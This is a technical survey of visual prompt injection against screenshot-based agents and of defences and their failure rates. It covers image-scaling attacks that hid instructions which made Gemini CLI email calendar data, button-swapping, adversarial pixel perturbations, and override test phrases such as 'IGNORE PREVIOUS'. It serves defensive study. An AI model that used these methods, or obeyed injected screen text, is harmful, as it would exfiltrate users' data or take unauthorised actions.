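WAInjectBench tests twelve detectors, half of them on text and half on images, against six published attacks. The image set has 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images, and the text set has 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless passages. Two annotators marked which malicious passages contained an explicit instruction. The detection and false-alarm rates on screenshots were as follows:

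| Detector | EIA | Pop-up | WASP | VPI-Bench | WebInject | Altered product photos | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 77.6% | 75.5% | 92.9% | 93.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, prompted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned | 30.2% | 57.9% | 57.1% | 11.0% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 12.1% |
| CLIP embedding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.5% | 2.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
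| JailGuard | 5.7% | 8.3% | 3.6% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Alarm if any detector flags | 84.1% | 84.7% | 100% | 95.2% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 16.8% |

The detectors largely failed on the two attacks that change pixels imperceptibly, WebInject and the altered product photos. Even all five detectors combined caught only about one in eight of these attacks, which is below their combined false-alarm rate. Newer models read screenshots better than GPT-4o, but that doesn't help here because these attacks add nothing legible to the screenshot. *WARD* says that its guard may also fail against WebInject.

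The text detectors also did poorly on attacks that contain no explicit instruction. GPT-4o, prompted to examine text, caught 92% of the EIA passages that contained an instruction and none of those that didn't. One of the missed passages reads "This is the right place to input the address". Another attack without an instruction puts a false claim about a product's price into an image caption. When Liu, Wang and colleagues rewrote the WASP posts by hand to remove the explicit instructions, the same detector's success rate fell from 70% to 36%.

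Some attacks were easier to detect from images than from text. Nearly all the text detectors classified pop-up wording such as "Please click [25]" as harmless, and the best caught about 1%. GPT-4o caught three quarters of the same attack from the screenshot, presumably because a pop-up over a page is conspicuous regardless of its wording.

The benchmark doesn't include blurred, compressed or shrunken screenshots, but its results suggest how these would affect detection. If a detector relies on explicit wording, an attack that was easy to detect becomes hard to detect when the wording is illegible. Detection of large pop-ups should suffer less than detection of short instructions in posts, because the pop-ups' shape and position remain visible.

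A developer could keep small text legible by cutting the screenshot into full-resolution tiles and checking each one, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that for text, a false-alarm rate of 2.5% per passage becomes 15.5% per page, with an average of 6.7 passages per page. If errors are independent, six tiles with a 5% false-alarm rate each would give a rate of 26% per screenshot.

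### Checking the action against the task

DeAction, the action guard from Ning and colleagues, checks whether a proposed action serves the user's instruction, avoids unauthorised harm and could plausibly advance the task. An action can pass even if it is inefficient or unsuccessful. The same checks also catch the agent's own mistakes, and 438 of the 1,000 misaligned actions in DeAction's benchmark involved no attacker.

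The balance between missed actions and false alarms depends heavily on the model behind the guard. The false-alarm rates here are again calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Model behind DeAction | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 86.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 76.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.3% | 12.4% |

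DeAction with the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B cut attack success against the screenshot-only agent from 92.0% to 60.9% on the innocuous-looking pop-ups of Zhang and colleagues, but the rate rose to 88.3% once attackers adapted. DeAction mostly blocked requests to allow notifications or install a browser extension, which had nothing to do with the user's task. A request to sign in again is harder to reject as irrelevant, because signing in is often a real step in the task.

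#### Clicks, typing and old summaries

The size of the screenshot that DeAction's model receives depends on the model provider. When DeAction uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 1920×1080 screenshot shrinks to 1456×819, so a letter 12 pixels tall becomes 9 pixels tall.

A poor image probably harms the guard's judgement of clicks more than its judgement of typing. If the agent proposes to type a bank account number or run a command, the guard receives the text itself, however blurred the screen is. For a click, it has only the coordinates and the image. If it can't read the button's label, it may stop a harmless click, or guess from the surroundings and approve a harmful one.

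Errors can also persist after the image improves, because DeAction keeps only written summaries of earlier steps. If the summary of a blurred frame is wrong, the guard still uses it in later decisions and cannot check it against the earlier screenshot.

Its benchmark is unlikely to reveal these problems because Ning and colleagues kept only attack runs that succeeded, so the injected text was legible enough for an agent to act on it.

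### The visual confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, apply the idea to agents that work from pixels. An agent receives a screenshot s′ and chooses a click. It intends to hit one element, e_perceived, but the coordinates on the real display belong to another, e_actual. The failure occurs whenever

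e_actual ≠ e_perceived.

An agent can authorise an action it would have refused if it had seen the screen correctly. The paper names three causes: the agent misjudges a position, someone alters the screenshot, or the screen changes before the click.

The evidence cited to show that misjudged click positions will remain common is dated. It comes from a hard benchmark of professional software, where GPT-4o scored 0.8% and the best system listed scored 48.1%, and the models are from 2024 and 2025. But the security argument doesn't depend on a high error rate, because an agent that rarely misses can still do serious damage if it mistakenly clicks a button that deletes an account.

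#### Swapping two buttons

Liu, He and colleagues built ScreenSwap to show how little an attacker needs. It assumes the attacker already controls the software that passes screenshots to the model. On a security team's dashboard, eight lines of Python swap the images of two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials". A model trying to acknowledge an alert would then return the coordinates of the reset button.

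The researchers demonstrated the swap without a model. They clicked the coordinates that a deceived model would have chosen, and the real dashboard opened the dialog for resetting credentials. This confirms that the swap redirects a click, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would be deceived. The altered image contains only genuine pixels from the interface, so it has no adversarial noise or injected instructions for a detector to find.

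#### Checking a crop and the stated reason

Their defence runs outside the agent and examines each click in four steps:

1. It cuts a 100×100-pixel square from the screenshot, centred on the click.
2. It turns the square into an embedding and finds the most similar picture in two reference sets, one of restricted buttons and one of permitted buttons.
3. It does the same with the agent's written reasoning, using reference sets of dangerous and safe intentions.
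4. It blocks the click if either the picture or the reasoning is closer to the restricted set.

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). The whole check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

The check never compares the picture directly with the agent's reasoning. If an agent means to click "Save" but clicks "Cancel", both the button and the stated intention can match permitted examples, so the click goes through. The defence catches a mismatch only when the clicked button looks dangerous or unfamiliar.

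The largest test used 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications, with one correct click and three simulated misses on each. The best version of the check blocked 87.4% of the misses and 11.2% of the correct clicks, for an F1 of 0.915. That score is high largely because three quarters of the test clicks were wrong; a check that blocked every click would have scored 0.857. If only 5% of clicks were wrong, about seven in ten blocked clicks would be correct. Assuming independent errors, a 20-click task with no wrong clicks would have a 91% chance of being interrupted at least once.

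In a smaller test of 20 cases with identical grey buttons such as "Send", checking the picture caught none of the ten dangerous clicks, while checking the agent's reasoning caught all ten. But the stated reasons were blunt, such as "Sending stolen API keys to external server", and a deceived agent would seldom describe its action that way. In another test, of 13 scenarios modelled on a safety benchmark, the full check blocked all seven harmful clicks and two of the six safe ones. Liu, He and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the seven was a real mismatch between intention and target, and that the check stopped the other six because the buttons themselves looked dangerous.

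#### Which screenshot the check receives

The defence works only if the guard receives a genuine screenshot. If the compromised software also sends its altered image to the guard, the square around the click shows "Acknowledge Alert", and the guard approves a click that resets credentials. The guard therefore has to capture the display itself, through software that the agent can't modify. Under this threat model, a separate guard model adds little protection if it receives the agent's copy of the screenshot.

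The screenshot's scale also matters, because the crop is always 100×100 pixels. On a half-size screenshot, the crop covers a 200×200 area of the original screen and takes in neighbouring buttons. On a Retina capture with two pixels per unit, it covers only a 50×50-unit area and may contain part of one label. The reference pictures don't change with the screenshot's scale, so a developer would have to rescale the crop to match them.

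Liu, He and colleagues didn't test blurred or compressed crops. A large red button should still be recognisable in them, since its colour fills most of the crop. Small toolbar icons already caused most of the remaining errors in clean images, and they have the least detail to lose.

### When the screen changes before the click

Even a correct verdict on a genuine screenshot applies only to the moment of capture. If the screen changes afterwards, the click can land on something no one checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. *Visual Confused Deputy* lists it as a cause, but its defence doesn't cover it.

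The exposed period W runs from the moment the screen matched the captured image to the moment the click lands. For a guard that works alongside the agent,

W = d_frame + max(T_agent, T_guard) + d_click,

where d_frame is the age of the image when the software captures it, T_agent and T_guard are the processing times, and d_click is the time the click takes to arrive. An action guard has to wait for the agent's proposal, so the two processing times add up instead.

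Chen and colleagues measured 5.4 to 7.7 seconds per action for the agents they tested and 2.2 or 3.2 seconds for their guard, so the guard didn't extend the exposed period. *WARD* timed the same guard at 9.6 seconds or more on VPI-Bench, which would make it slower than the agents. If something important on the screen changes at random times, once a minute on average, the chance of a change during an exposed period of W seconds is 1 − e^(−W/60), or about 10% for 6 seconds and 15% for 9.6 seconds. An attacker who controls the page can cause a change deliberately, using a script that moves a button a second or two after the page loads.

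To catch changes made after the first check, a guard can capture the screen again just before clicking and recheck the target. On a local machine, a 14-millisecond check leaves little time for anything to change. Rechecking is less effective on a remote display. If frames arrive 200 milliseconds late and clicks take another 100, the screen can change unnoticed during a 314-millisecond period, and a faster guard can't reduce the 300 milliseconds that come from the connection. If the stream stalls, the second capture can show the same old frame as the first, so comparing them will reveal no change even if the remote screen has changed.

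Degradation also makes screenshots harder to compare. Two captures of an unchanged remote screen can differ because the codec sharpened the picture between them, so a rule that requires identical pixels would block harmless clicks. A looser rule may miss a one-word change on a button. Running the final check on the remote machine avoids the delay and the compression, but the developer needs permission to install software there.

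## Instructions that appear only after an image is shrunk

Shrinking a screenshot usually makes an injected instruction harder to read, but an attacker can prepare a picture that looks harmless at full size and contains legible text once it is shrunk. A safety check that inspects the screenshot before it is resized could miss an instruction that the agent can read. Such pictures have worked against deployed products, but the most careful study found a strong effect only when images were shrunk much more than most screenshots are.

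### Why a picture can read differently at two sizes

When software shrinks a picture from 512×512 pixels to 64×64, each output pixel replaces an 8×8 block of input pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling uses only one of the 64 pixels in that block, and OpenCV's bicubic mode uses 16, with most of the weight on the middle four. An attacker who changes only the pixels that affect the result can control the small picture while leaving most of the large one unchanged.

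A kernel that averages the whole block prevents this, but averaging also removes fine texture while keeping coarse shapes, which can reveal hidden text. For example, the brightness in a photograph of foliage might vary randomly from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 40 levels, enough to hide faint letters 10 levels darker than the leaves around them. Averaging 64 independent values divides their standard deviation by √64 = 8, so the texture's variation drops to 5 levels, while wide letter strokes stay 10 levels darker and become visible. Real textures have some coarse structure that averaging doesn't remove, so in practice the letters stand out less than in this example.

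Letters hidden in texture are probably the greater concern for an agent that works from screenshots. The position of the attacker's picture in the screenshot depends on the page layout and how far the agent has scrolled. A one-pixel shift can move the altered pixels away from the positions that nearest-neighbour downscaling copies, but it hardly affects letter strokes eight pixels wide.

### From image classifiers to deployed products

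The early attacks targeted image classifiers that required a fixed input size. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) describes one that Xiao and colleagues demonstrated in 2019, in which a picture of sheep turned into a wolf when shrunk. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues at TU Braunschweig traced the weakness to the way downsampling and smoothing interact, and proposed a defence against scaling attacks.

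Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) applied image scaling to prompt injection. The security company's main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models, connected to the automation service Zapier. A user uploads a harmless-looking picture, the system shrinks it, and the model reads the text that appears. The model then uses Zapier to send the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address.

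The attack depended on permissive settings as well as a crafted image. Trail of Bits used what it calls the default configuration for the Zapier connection, which makes Gemini CLI approve every tool call without asking the user. A confirmation prompt would have given them a chance to stop the email.

The researchers also report success against Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI service Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, a Google tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio still showed the user the full-size picture. Products resize images in different ways, so the researchers first had to identify each one's method by sending it test patterns such as checkerboards. They describe demonstrations but give no success rates, so their work doesn't show how reliable the attack is. Neither their post nor TechRadar's article about it, *AI chatbot users beware*, includes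 a response from Google or Genspark.

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and to show users the exact image the model receives. A preview is practical for a single upload, but few users would inspect the resized copy of every screenshot in a 50-step task. The company's main recommendation is that text in an image should not be able to trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. This suits computer-use agents better because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the text. It may also help against injection through other kinds of preprocessing. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, lists audio transformations and dithering as further routes in its abstract.

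### Chameleon and its missing baseline

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) describes a program that automatically searches for an image whose hidden instructions take effect after it is shrunk. The program makes small random changes to the pixels, sends the result to Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the response and adjusts the changes, for up to 50 rounds. According to the abstract, the attack succeeded 84.5% of the time across varying scaling factors, while static attacks, which don't use the model's responses, averaged 32.1%.

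Neither figure appears in the paper's results, which give 87 successes in 100 trials for one search method and 91 in 100 for another, a difference small enough to be chance. The results include no static attacks, so readers can't check the claimed advantage. The trials used only 20 pictures and one model, and Zeeshan and Satti tested no defences. Their timings are also hard to reconcile. At the stated average of 26 seconds per model call, 23 rounds would take about ten minutes, but the paper gives an average of 127 seconds per successful attack.

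The paper doesn't report how the model responded to the same pictures at full size, so it is also unclear whether shrinking caused the successes. The attack succeeded between 86% and 92% of the time, whichever kernel the researchers used. They take this as evidence that the attack works across different systems, but changes that work equally well with every kernel might also work without resizing.

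The paper calls the changes imperceptible but reports no test with human viewers. With the first search method, the average change was 0.085 of the full brightness range, or about 22 levels out of 255. By comparison, the attacks on grounding models described earlier changed each pixel by at most 16 levels.

### Letters hidden in texture

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, did compare the two sizes. In their main test, an attack counts as a success only if the model fails to recover the hidden text at 512×512 pixels and recovers it from a smaller copy. The success rate at width r is

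ASR(r) = (1/N) Σ_i (1 − b_i,512) · b_i,r,

where N is the number of pictures and b is 1 if the model recovers the text of picture i at that width and 0 if it doesn't. A picture whose text is readable at both sizes counts as a failure, although it could still work as an ordinary visible injection.

The researchers used an image generator to blend letters into busy scenes such as a coral reef, a wicker basket and a snowy forest. They trained it over several rounds on the pictures that met the two-size criterion for a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL. The 300 test cases combined 30 short messages, such as "CLICK DELETE" and "IGNORE PREVIOUS", with ten scenes. Four commercial models then described each picture and any text in it. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not given the pictures, judged whether each description contained the hidden message.

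| Model | Success at 64×64 | Success at 128×128 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.33% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.33% | 7.0% |
| Average | 58.75% | 17.68% |

The average success rate fell to 6.85% at 224×224 and 5.60% at 336×336, and no model exceeded 10.7% at either size. Some of the remaining successes may be due to ordinary variation, because a model can describe the same picture differently on two attempts.

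An attacker could get much of the effect without training a generator. An existing tool for blending QR codes into pictures reached a 41.08% success rate at 64×64. Further training eventually made the attack less effective, and a fourth round cut success on Claude to 38.67%.

These percentages measure whether a model reads the text when asked to look for it, which is easier for an attacker to achieve than making the model obey it. The small size also limits how much an attacker can write. If each letter is eight pixels wide, one line of a picture 64 pixels wide holds only eight characters. The VPI-Bench injection that told an agent to find a bank document and fill in a form would be hard to fit.

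#### Web agents told to look for hidden text

Zhao, Ji and colleagues also placed the pictures on a web page and gave the page to agents running Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o. The page had six ordinary controls, ten attacker-controlled elements, and a picture displayed at 512×512. The agents had to inspect the picture, identify any hidden text and use the controls to complete the task.

| Measure | Gemini 3 Flash, baseline | Gemini 3 Flash, attack | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, attack |
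|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reported the hidden text | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| Agent took a harmful action | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

The agents reported the hidden text much more often, but took harmful actions in only about 4% of runs. If each percentage comes from the same 300 cases, the number of runs with harmful actions rose from 7 to 12 for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o. Neither increase alone is large enough to rule out chance. The baseline pictures evidently contained hidden text too, so the comparison doesn't show how often an agent would interact with the attacker's elements if the picture were harmless.

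Shrinking may have had little to do with these results. The browser window was 1920×1080, and under OpenAI's usual limits GPT-4o would receive a copy about 1365×768, in which the picture is still 364 pixels wide. In the main test, success was already below 6% at 336 pixels. More likely, the agents found the hidden text so often because they were told to look for it, which an ordinary user's request wouldn't do.

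### What happens at ordinary screenshot sizes

The table shows how close real screenshots come to the conditions in the main test. It gives the width, in pixels, of a 512-pixel-wide picture after the full-screen capture containing it is shrunk to each size limit described earlier.

| Model and setting | On a 1920×1080 screen | On a 3840×2160 screen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, original or auto | 512 | 512 |
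| Claude 4.7 and later | 512 | 343 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, high | 512 | 273 |
| Other Claude models | 388 | 194 |
| GPT-4o, high or auto | 364 | 182 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 137 | 68 |

On a 1920×1080 screen, every setting except "low" leaves the picture wider than 336 pixels, so the risk from this type of picture should be small. On a 4K screen, older models receive a copy between 182 and 194 pixels wide, which is between the tested sizes at which attacks succeeded 17.68% and 6.85% of the time on average. The "low" setting leaves the picture 68 pixels wide, close to the size at which more than half of the attacks succeeded. These comparisons are approximate because Zhao, Ji and colleagues shrank isolated pictures instead of whole screenshots and didn't test most of the models in the table.

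Using a larger picture wouldn't help the attacker much. When a 4K screenshot shrinks to 0.67 of its width, each output pixel averages only about 2.2 input pixels, which reduces random texture by about a third, while shrinking to an eighth of the width reduces it by seven eighths.

An agent is unlikely to run at the "low" setting on a 4K screen, since ordinary 12-pixel letters would be less than 2 pixels tall. But thumbnails, archived copies and the images used in low-compute checks might still be that small, and a guard that receives one may raise an alarm over text that the agent can't read.

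### Why blur and JPEG compression don't remove the text

Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested whether degradation in a deployed system would accidentally destroy a carefully prepared picture. They used 100 new pictures, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the target model and a more lenient judge that also accepted partial recovery of the message. Without a defence, 68% of the attacks succeeded.

| Treatment | Attack success |
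|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Area resampling | 67% |
| 3×3 median filter | 67% |
| JPEG at quality 75, then area resampling | 69% |
| Gaussian blur of 1 pixel | 67% |
| Random masking, majority of five copies | 68% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, probably because the letters were large. A stroke that is one pixel wide at 64×64 is eight pixels wide at 512×512, so it easily survives a one-pixel blur. The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3×3 neighbourhood, which would remove a single altered pixel but leaves a broad stroke almost unchanged.

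JPEG compression also preserves such strokes well. At quality 75, the common libjpeg encoder rounds the average brightness of each 8×8 block to the nearest whole level, so the letters in the foliage example would remain, because they are 10 levels darker than their surroundings. Compression can erase thin, pale text on a web page, but it doesn't protect an agent against broad letters hidden in a photograph.

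### ScaleGuard

Zhao, Ji and colleagues also propose ScaleGuard, a detector for text that appears only in smaller copies of an image. A model reads the text in the 512-pixel view and in nine shrunken ones, made with three kernels (area, bicubic and Lanczos) at widths of 256, 128 and 64 pixels. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text missing from the 512-pixel view appears consistently in the smaller ones.

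The rule works like a vote. Let v_k be 1 if small view k contains such text and its wording is similar enough to what the other views show. ScaleGuard then rejects the picture when

v_1 + v_2 + … + v_9 ≥ τ,

where τ is the number of votes required. Requiring agreement prevents one misread copy from causing a false alarm. But text that appears only at 64 pixels can receive at most three votes, one for each kernel, so a threshold above three would miss it.

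The researchers set the vote and similarity thresholds on 30 attack pictures and 30 clean ones, allowing false alarms on at most 5% of the clean set. They then tested the fixed detector on different pictures:

| Measure | Original attack | After one round of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack pictures tested | 70 | 40 |
| Success without ScaleGuard | 61.4% | 42.5% |
| Success with ScaleGuard | 24.3% | 15.0% |
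| Attack pictures rejected | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Clean pictures rejected | 0 of 70 | 0 of 40 |

In the adaptation test, the attacker had access to the fixed detector, ScaleGuard. The researchers retrained the generator on eight pictures that had evaded the detector, then made new ones. ScaleGuard rejected fewer of the new pictures, but retraining had also made the attack less effective. Of the attacks that worked without a defence, the detector stopped about 60% before adaptation and 65% after. One round of retraining on eight examples is weak evidence of how well the detector would work against a persistent attacker.

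The size of the benefit also depends on how success is judged. When the researchers required an exact match with the hidden message, ScaleGuard reduced the success rate from 15.7% to 5.7% for the original attack and from 17.5% to 7.5% for the adapted attack. The drop for the adapted attack, from seven successes to three, isn't statistically significant. Without a defence, the original attack succeeded only about a quarter as often under this stricter rule, so many of its successes under the looser rule probably involved incomplete messages.

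#### Using it on screenshots

ScaleGuard's false-alarm rate on screenshots is unknown. It raised no alarms on the clean pictures, but the sets were so small that the true rate could still be several per cent. The pictures also matched the attack scenes, which were mostly photographs of textures with little text. A web page contains hundreds of small words that become illegible when shrunk. If the model misreads them in similar ways across several copies, its errors could resemble hidden text and trigger an alarm.

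The amount of processing would also rise. ScaleGuard needs ten views per picture, and Zhao, Ji and colleagues don't report how long it takes to process them. Reading the views one after another would take about ten times as long as reading one, while reading them in parallel would reduce the delay but not the total computation. It takes 12 512-pixel squares to cover a 1920×1080 screenshot, so each step of a task would require 120 views.

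A developer who controls the final resizing can use less compute by running an ordinary injection detector on the exact image the agent receives. That image contains any text revealed by shrinking, so checking this one view may be enough. If the model provider resizes the image later, the developer can often calculate its final size but may not know the kernel. ScaleGuard's use of several kernels is most useful in that case, although it doesn't include nearest-neighbour, and its "bicubic" may differ from the provider's. ScaleGuard also can't replace an ordinary detector, because it doesn't flag text that is already readable at full size.

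## Adversarial perturbations and attackers who know the defence

A check can look for letters hidden in a texture, because they become readable once the picture shrinks, but it can't find an adversarial perturbation this way. Such a perturbation is a set of small pixel changes computed to mislead a model, and it contains no text at any size. JPEG compression disrupts many of these perturbations when the attacker hasn't planned for it, but the published tests on screenshots don't show that it stops an attacker who has. Attackers who know the defence may not need these pixel changes. In one benchmark, rewording an ordinary-looking pop-up and changing its background got past every defence most of the time.

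### Small changes with a large effect

The attacker has an image x, a model f and the correct answer y, and looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where L measures the model's error and ε is the budget. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong answer and makes the model's output as close to it as possible. The main results below use a budget of 16/255, or 16 brightness levels, the same limit as in the attacks on grounding models described earlier.

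Such small changes can matter because a 1920×1080 screenshot has about 6.2 million values. Together, they shift a model's score by roughly Σ g_i δ_i, where δ_i is the change to value i and g_i is the score's sensitivity to it. An attacker who knows the sensitivities and can change each value by up to ε can make every change shift the score in the same direction, for a total shift of roughly ε Σ |g_i|. The effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out. A check that tolerates noise, as SnapGuard did in its noise test, can therefore still fail against a computed perturbation.

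What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. With full access, they have the model's weights and can calculate its sensitivities directly. With partial access, they can submit inputs and observe the responses, or they know how a defence works but don't have its weights. With no access, they have to build the attack on a different model and hope it transfers. Anyone can have full access to an open-weight model, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their main commercial models private.

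### Misdirected clicks

In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked OS-Atlas-Base-7B and UGround-V1-7B, two of the grounding models from the 2025 tests at two resolutions. Both models write a click position as digits on a scale from 0 to 1000. On a screen 1920 pixels wide, changing the hundreds digit of the horizontal position by one moves the click 192 pixels, while changing the ones digit by one moves it about 2 pixels. Unlike earlier attacks, theirs accounts for this difference.

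The researchers attacked each model with full access to it and a perturbation budget of 16/255, using the ScreenSpot-v2 tasks that the model had answered correctly on clean screenshots. In the untargeted test, any click outside the correct element counted as a successful attack. In the targeted test, the click had to land on another element, chosen at random from the same screen.

| Goal and method | OS-Atlas | UGround |
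|---|---|---|
| Any wrong click, MissClick | 75.07% | 72.93% |
| Any wrong click, best earlier method | 58.45% | 42.21% |
| Chosen wrong element, MissClick | 44.86% | 62.67% |
| Chosen wrong element, earlier method | 13.13% | 15.61% |

On subsets of 300 tasks, a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255 still caused a wrong click in about 54% of the evaluated cases on both models. The click landed on the attacker's chosen element in 24.91% of cases on OS-Atlas and 34.67% on UGround.

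The budget appears to apply after at least part of the models' preprocessing. In their figures, Ran and Zhao calculate the perturbation by comparing the adversarial image with "the processed clean image", without any further resizing. Their settings list a maximum of 1,024 pixels, which probably means 1,024 patches of 28×28 pixels. If so, a 1920×1080 screenshot would have shrunk to about 1195×672 before the attack.

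An attacker who controls only a web page can't edit the image at that point. They would need access to the software that passes screenshots to the model, and with that access they could swap two buttons instead, as in the ScreenSwap demonstration. The MissClick rates therefore measure how fragile these models are, not how often a malicious website would succeed.

Attacks aimed at a chosen element transferred poorly between the two models. Images made for OS-Atlas worked on UGround in 3.37% of cases, and images made for UGround worked on OS-Atlas in 8.71%. Causing any wrong click was easier. With an earlier method, images made for UGround made OS-Atlas miss in 54.72% of cases. An attacker without access to the target model is therefore more likely to disrupt it than to control exactly where it clicks.

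### Perturbations on a real display

The pixel values in a screenshot can differ from those of the web page. The computer may adjust the page's colours using the monitor's colour profile, a file that describes how the monitor reproduces colour, and the agent's software then resizes the result. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *EnvInjection*, accounted for both steps when they computed their perturbations. They later renamed the attack WebInject, the name used in the detector benchmarks described earlier.

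The tests covered 212 real and 500 generated web pages and five open-weight models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. On one 4K monitor, the attack succeeded in 96.3% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the model. Perturbations computed from a screenshot and added to the page without allowing for the colour profile never succeeded, partly because the test was strict. The model had to output the exact action the attacker wanted, so a click one pixel away from the chosen point would have counted as a failure.

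Wang and colleagues also computed single perturbations meant to work on up to five monitors, three physical and two simulated. The monitors had different sizes, so the perturbation had to fit the area they shared. Attack success fell only slightly as the number of monitors grew. But the attacker had planned for every monitor in the test, so the results don't show how well the attack works on a monitor the attacker didn't expect. The experiments also didn't include JPEG compression or a remote-desktop stream. An agent on a virtual desktop may have no monitor-specific profile, which would give the attacker one less thing to predict.

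WebInject requires control of the page's code. Liu and colleagues describe the attacker in WAInjectBench as the website's owner. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of attacks through commercial content on web pages, notes that an ordinary merchant on someone else's site has less control. A malicious owner could also use a visible trick, but human visitors would be more likely to notice it. Wang and colleagues didn't test WebInject on closed models.

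Du and colleagues include pixel perturbations among the attacks SnapGuard should detect, but the WebInject images in their test came from a benchmark older than SnapGuard, so the attackers could not have adapted to it.

### A single product picture

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker control of only one picture, such as a product thumbnail. The agents choose from a list of labelled elements instead of writing pixel coordinates. The attack, called WebMirage, succeeds if the agent clicks the attacker's item when it had chosen a different one on the clean page.

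The researchers computed each perturbation with full access to an open-weight model and accounted for the model's resizing of images. They also varied the picture's position and the items around it. Across 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop, the attack succeeded 91.9% of the time on average, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier method. Most of the six models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current commercial agents.

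The attack's success rate was 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points lower on page arrangements not used in the optimisation. It was lowest on home-service sites, at 69% to 80%, which Han and colleagues attribute partly to thumbnails that are often smaller. Success also rose with the perturbation budget. On shopping tasks, it was 73.2% at 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255.

The same pictures worked 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5% to 23.8% on models with a different architecture. Keeping the exact model secret may therefore give a developer little protection if the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one.

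Three existing defences hardly helped, leaving attack success between 86.5% and 91.9%. One looks for injected text, another compares separately generated captions with the agent's interpretation of the page's images, and the third checks whether an action is risky. An agent can choose one product over another without triggering any of them. Replacing the labels on the list with random codes cut attack success on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents then completed only 15.9% of the same tasks when there was no attack.

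### Whether compression or resizing protects

Compression and resizing may weaken an adversarial perturbation by removing fine detail that it depends on. If neighbouring pixels change by +16 and −16, averaging them during resizing cancels the change. JPEG compression has a similar effect. On a flat grey area, a random-looking pattern of ±16 levels typically gives each of the 64 waves in a JPEG block an amplitude of about 16. At quality 75, the finest waves have divisors of about 50, so the encoder rounds amplitudes below about 25 to zero, which removes nearly nine in ten of these waves. The coarsest waves have divisors below 10, and most of them remain.

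Ran and Zhao applied JPEG compression and a mild blur to whole screenshots, while Han and colleagues applied them to every product picture on the page:

| Measure | No treatment | JPEG, quality 75 | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| MissClick, any wrong click, OS-Atlas | 75.07% | 19.61% | 20.92% |
| MissClick, any wrong click, UGround | 72.93% | 16.83% | 13.09% |
| MissClick, chosen element, OS-Atlas | 44.86% | 4.55% | 3.12% |
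| MissClick, chosen element, UGround | 62.67% | 3.75% | 2.25% |
| WebMirage, average | 91.9% | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| Correct without an attack, OS-Atlas | 84.20% | 79.25% | 80.82% |
| Correct without an attack, UGround | 88.29% | 87.50% | 87.66% |
| Correct without an attack, WebMirage agents | 100% | 89.3% | 100% |

Compression stopped nearly all MissClick attacks aimed at a chosen element. In the untargeted test, the attack probably didn't cause some of the remaining wrong clicks. JPEG compression alone made OS-Atlas fail at least 6% of the tasks it had previously completed, and the same kind of error would count as a successful attack.

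WebMirage withstood the same treatments much better. One likely reason is that its perturbations already had to work across many page arrangements, so they depended less on the exact pixels of one screenshot. Its agents also choose from a short list, which requires less precision than hitting a coordinate. Stronger treatment can reduce the attack further, but at a high cost. Random noise of up to 16/255 lowered WebMirage's success to 45.7% and the agents' accuracy without an attack to 58.5%. (The 100% starting accuracy in the table comes from how the researchers selected the tasks.)

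The reply to the case for compression is that an attacker can include the expected changes in the calculation. Instead of maximising the error on one image, they maximise the average error over a set of transformations T:

maximise E_{t∼T} [L(f(t(x + δ)), y)] with |δ_i| ≤ ε,

where t might be a particular size, colour profile or compression level. The approach, known as Expectation over Transformation, comes from research on image classifiers, where it made perturbations more robust to geometric changes. That history shows that the idea can work, but doesn't give a success rate for screenshots.

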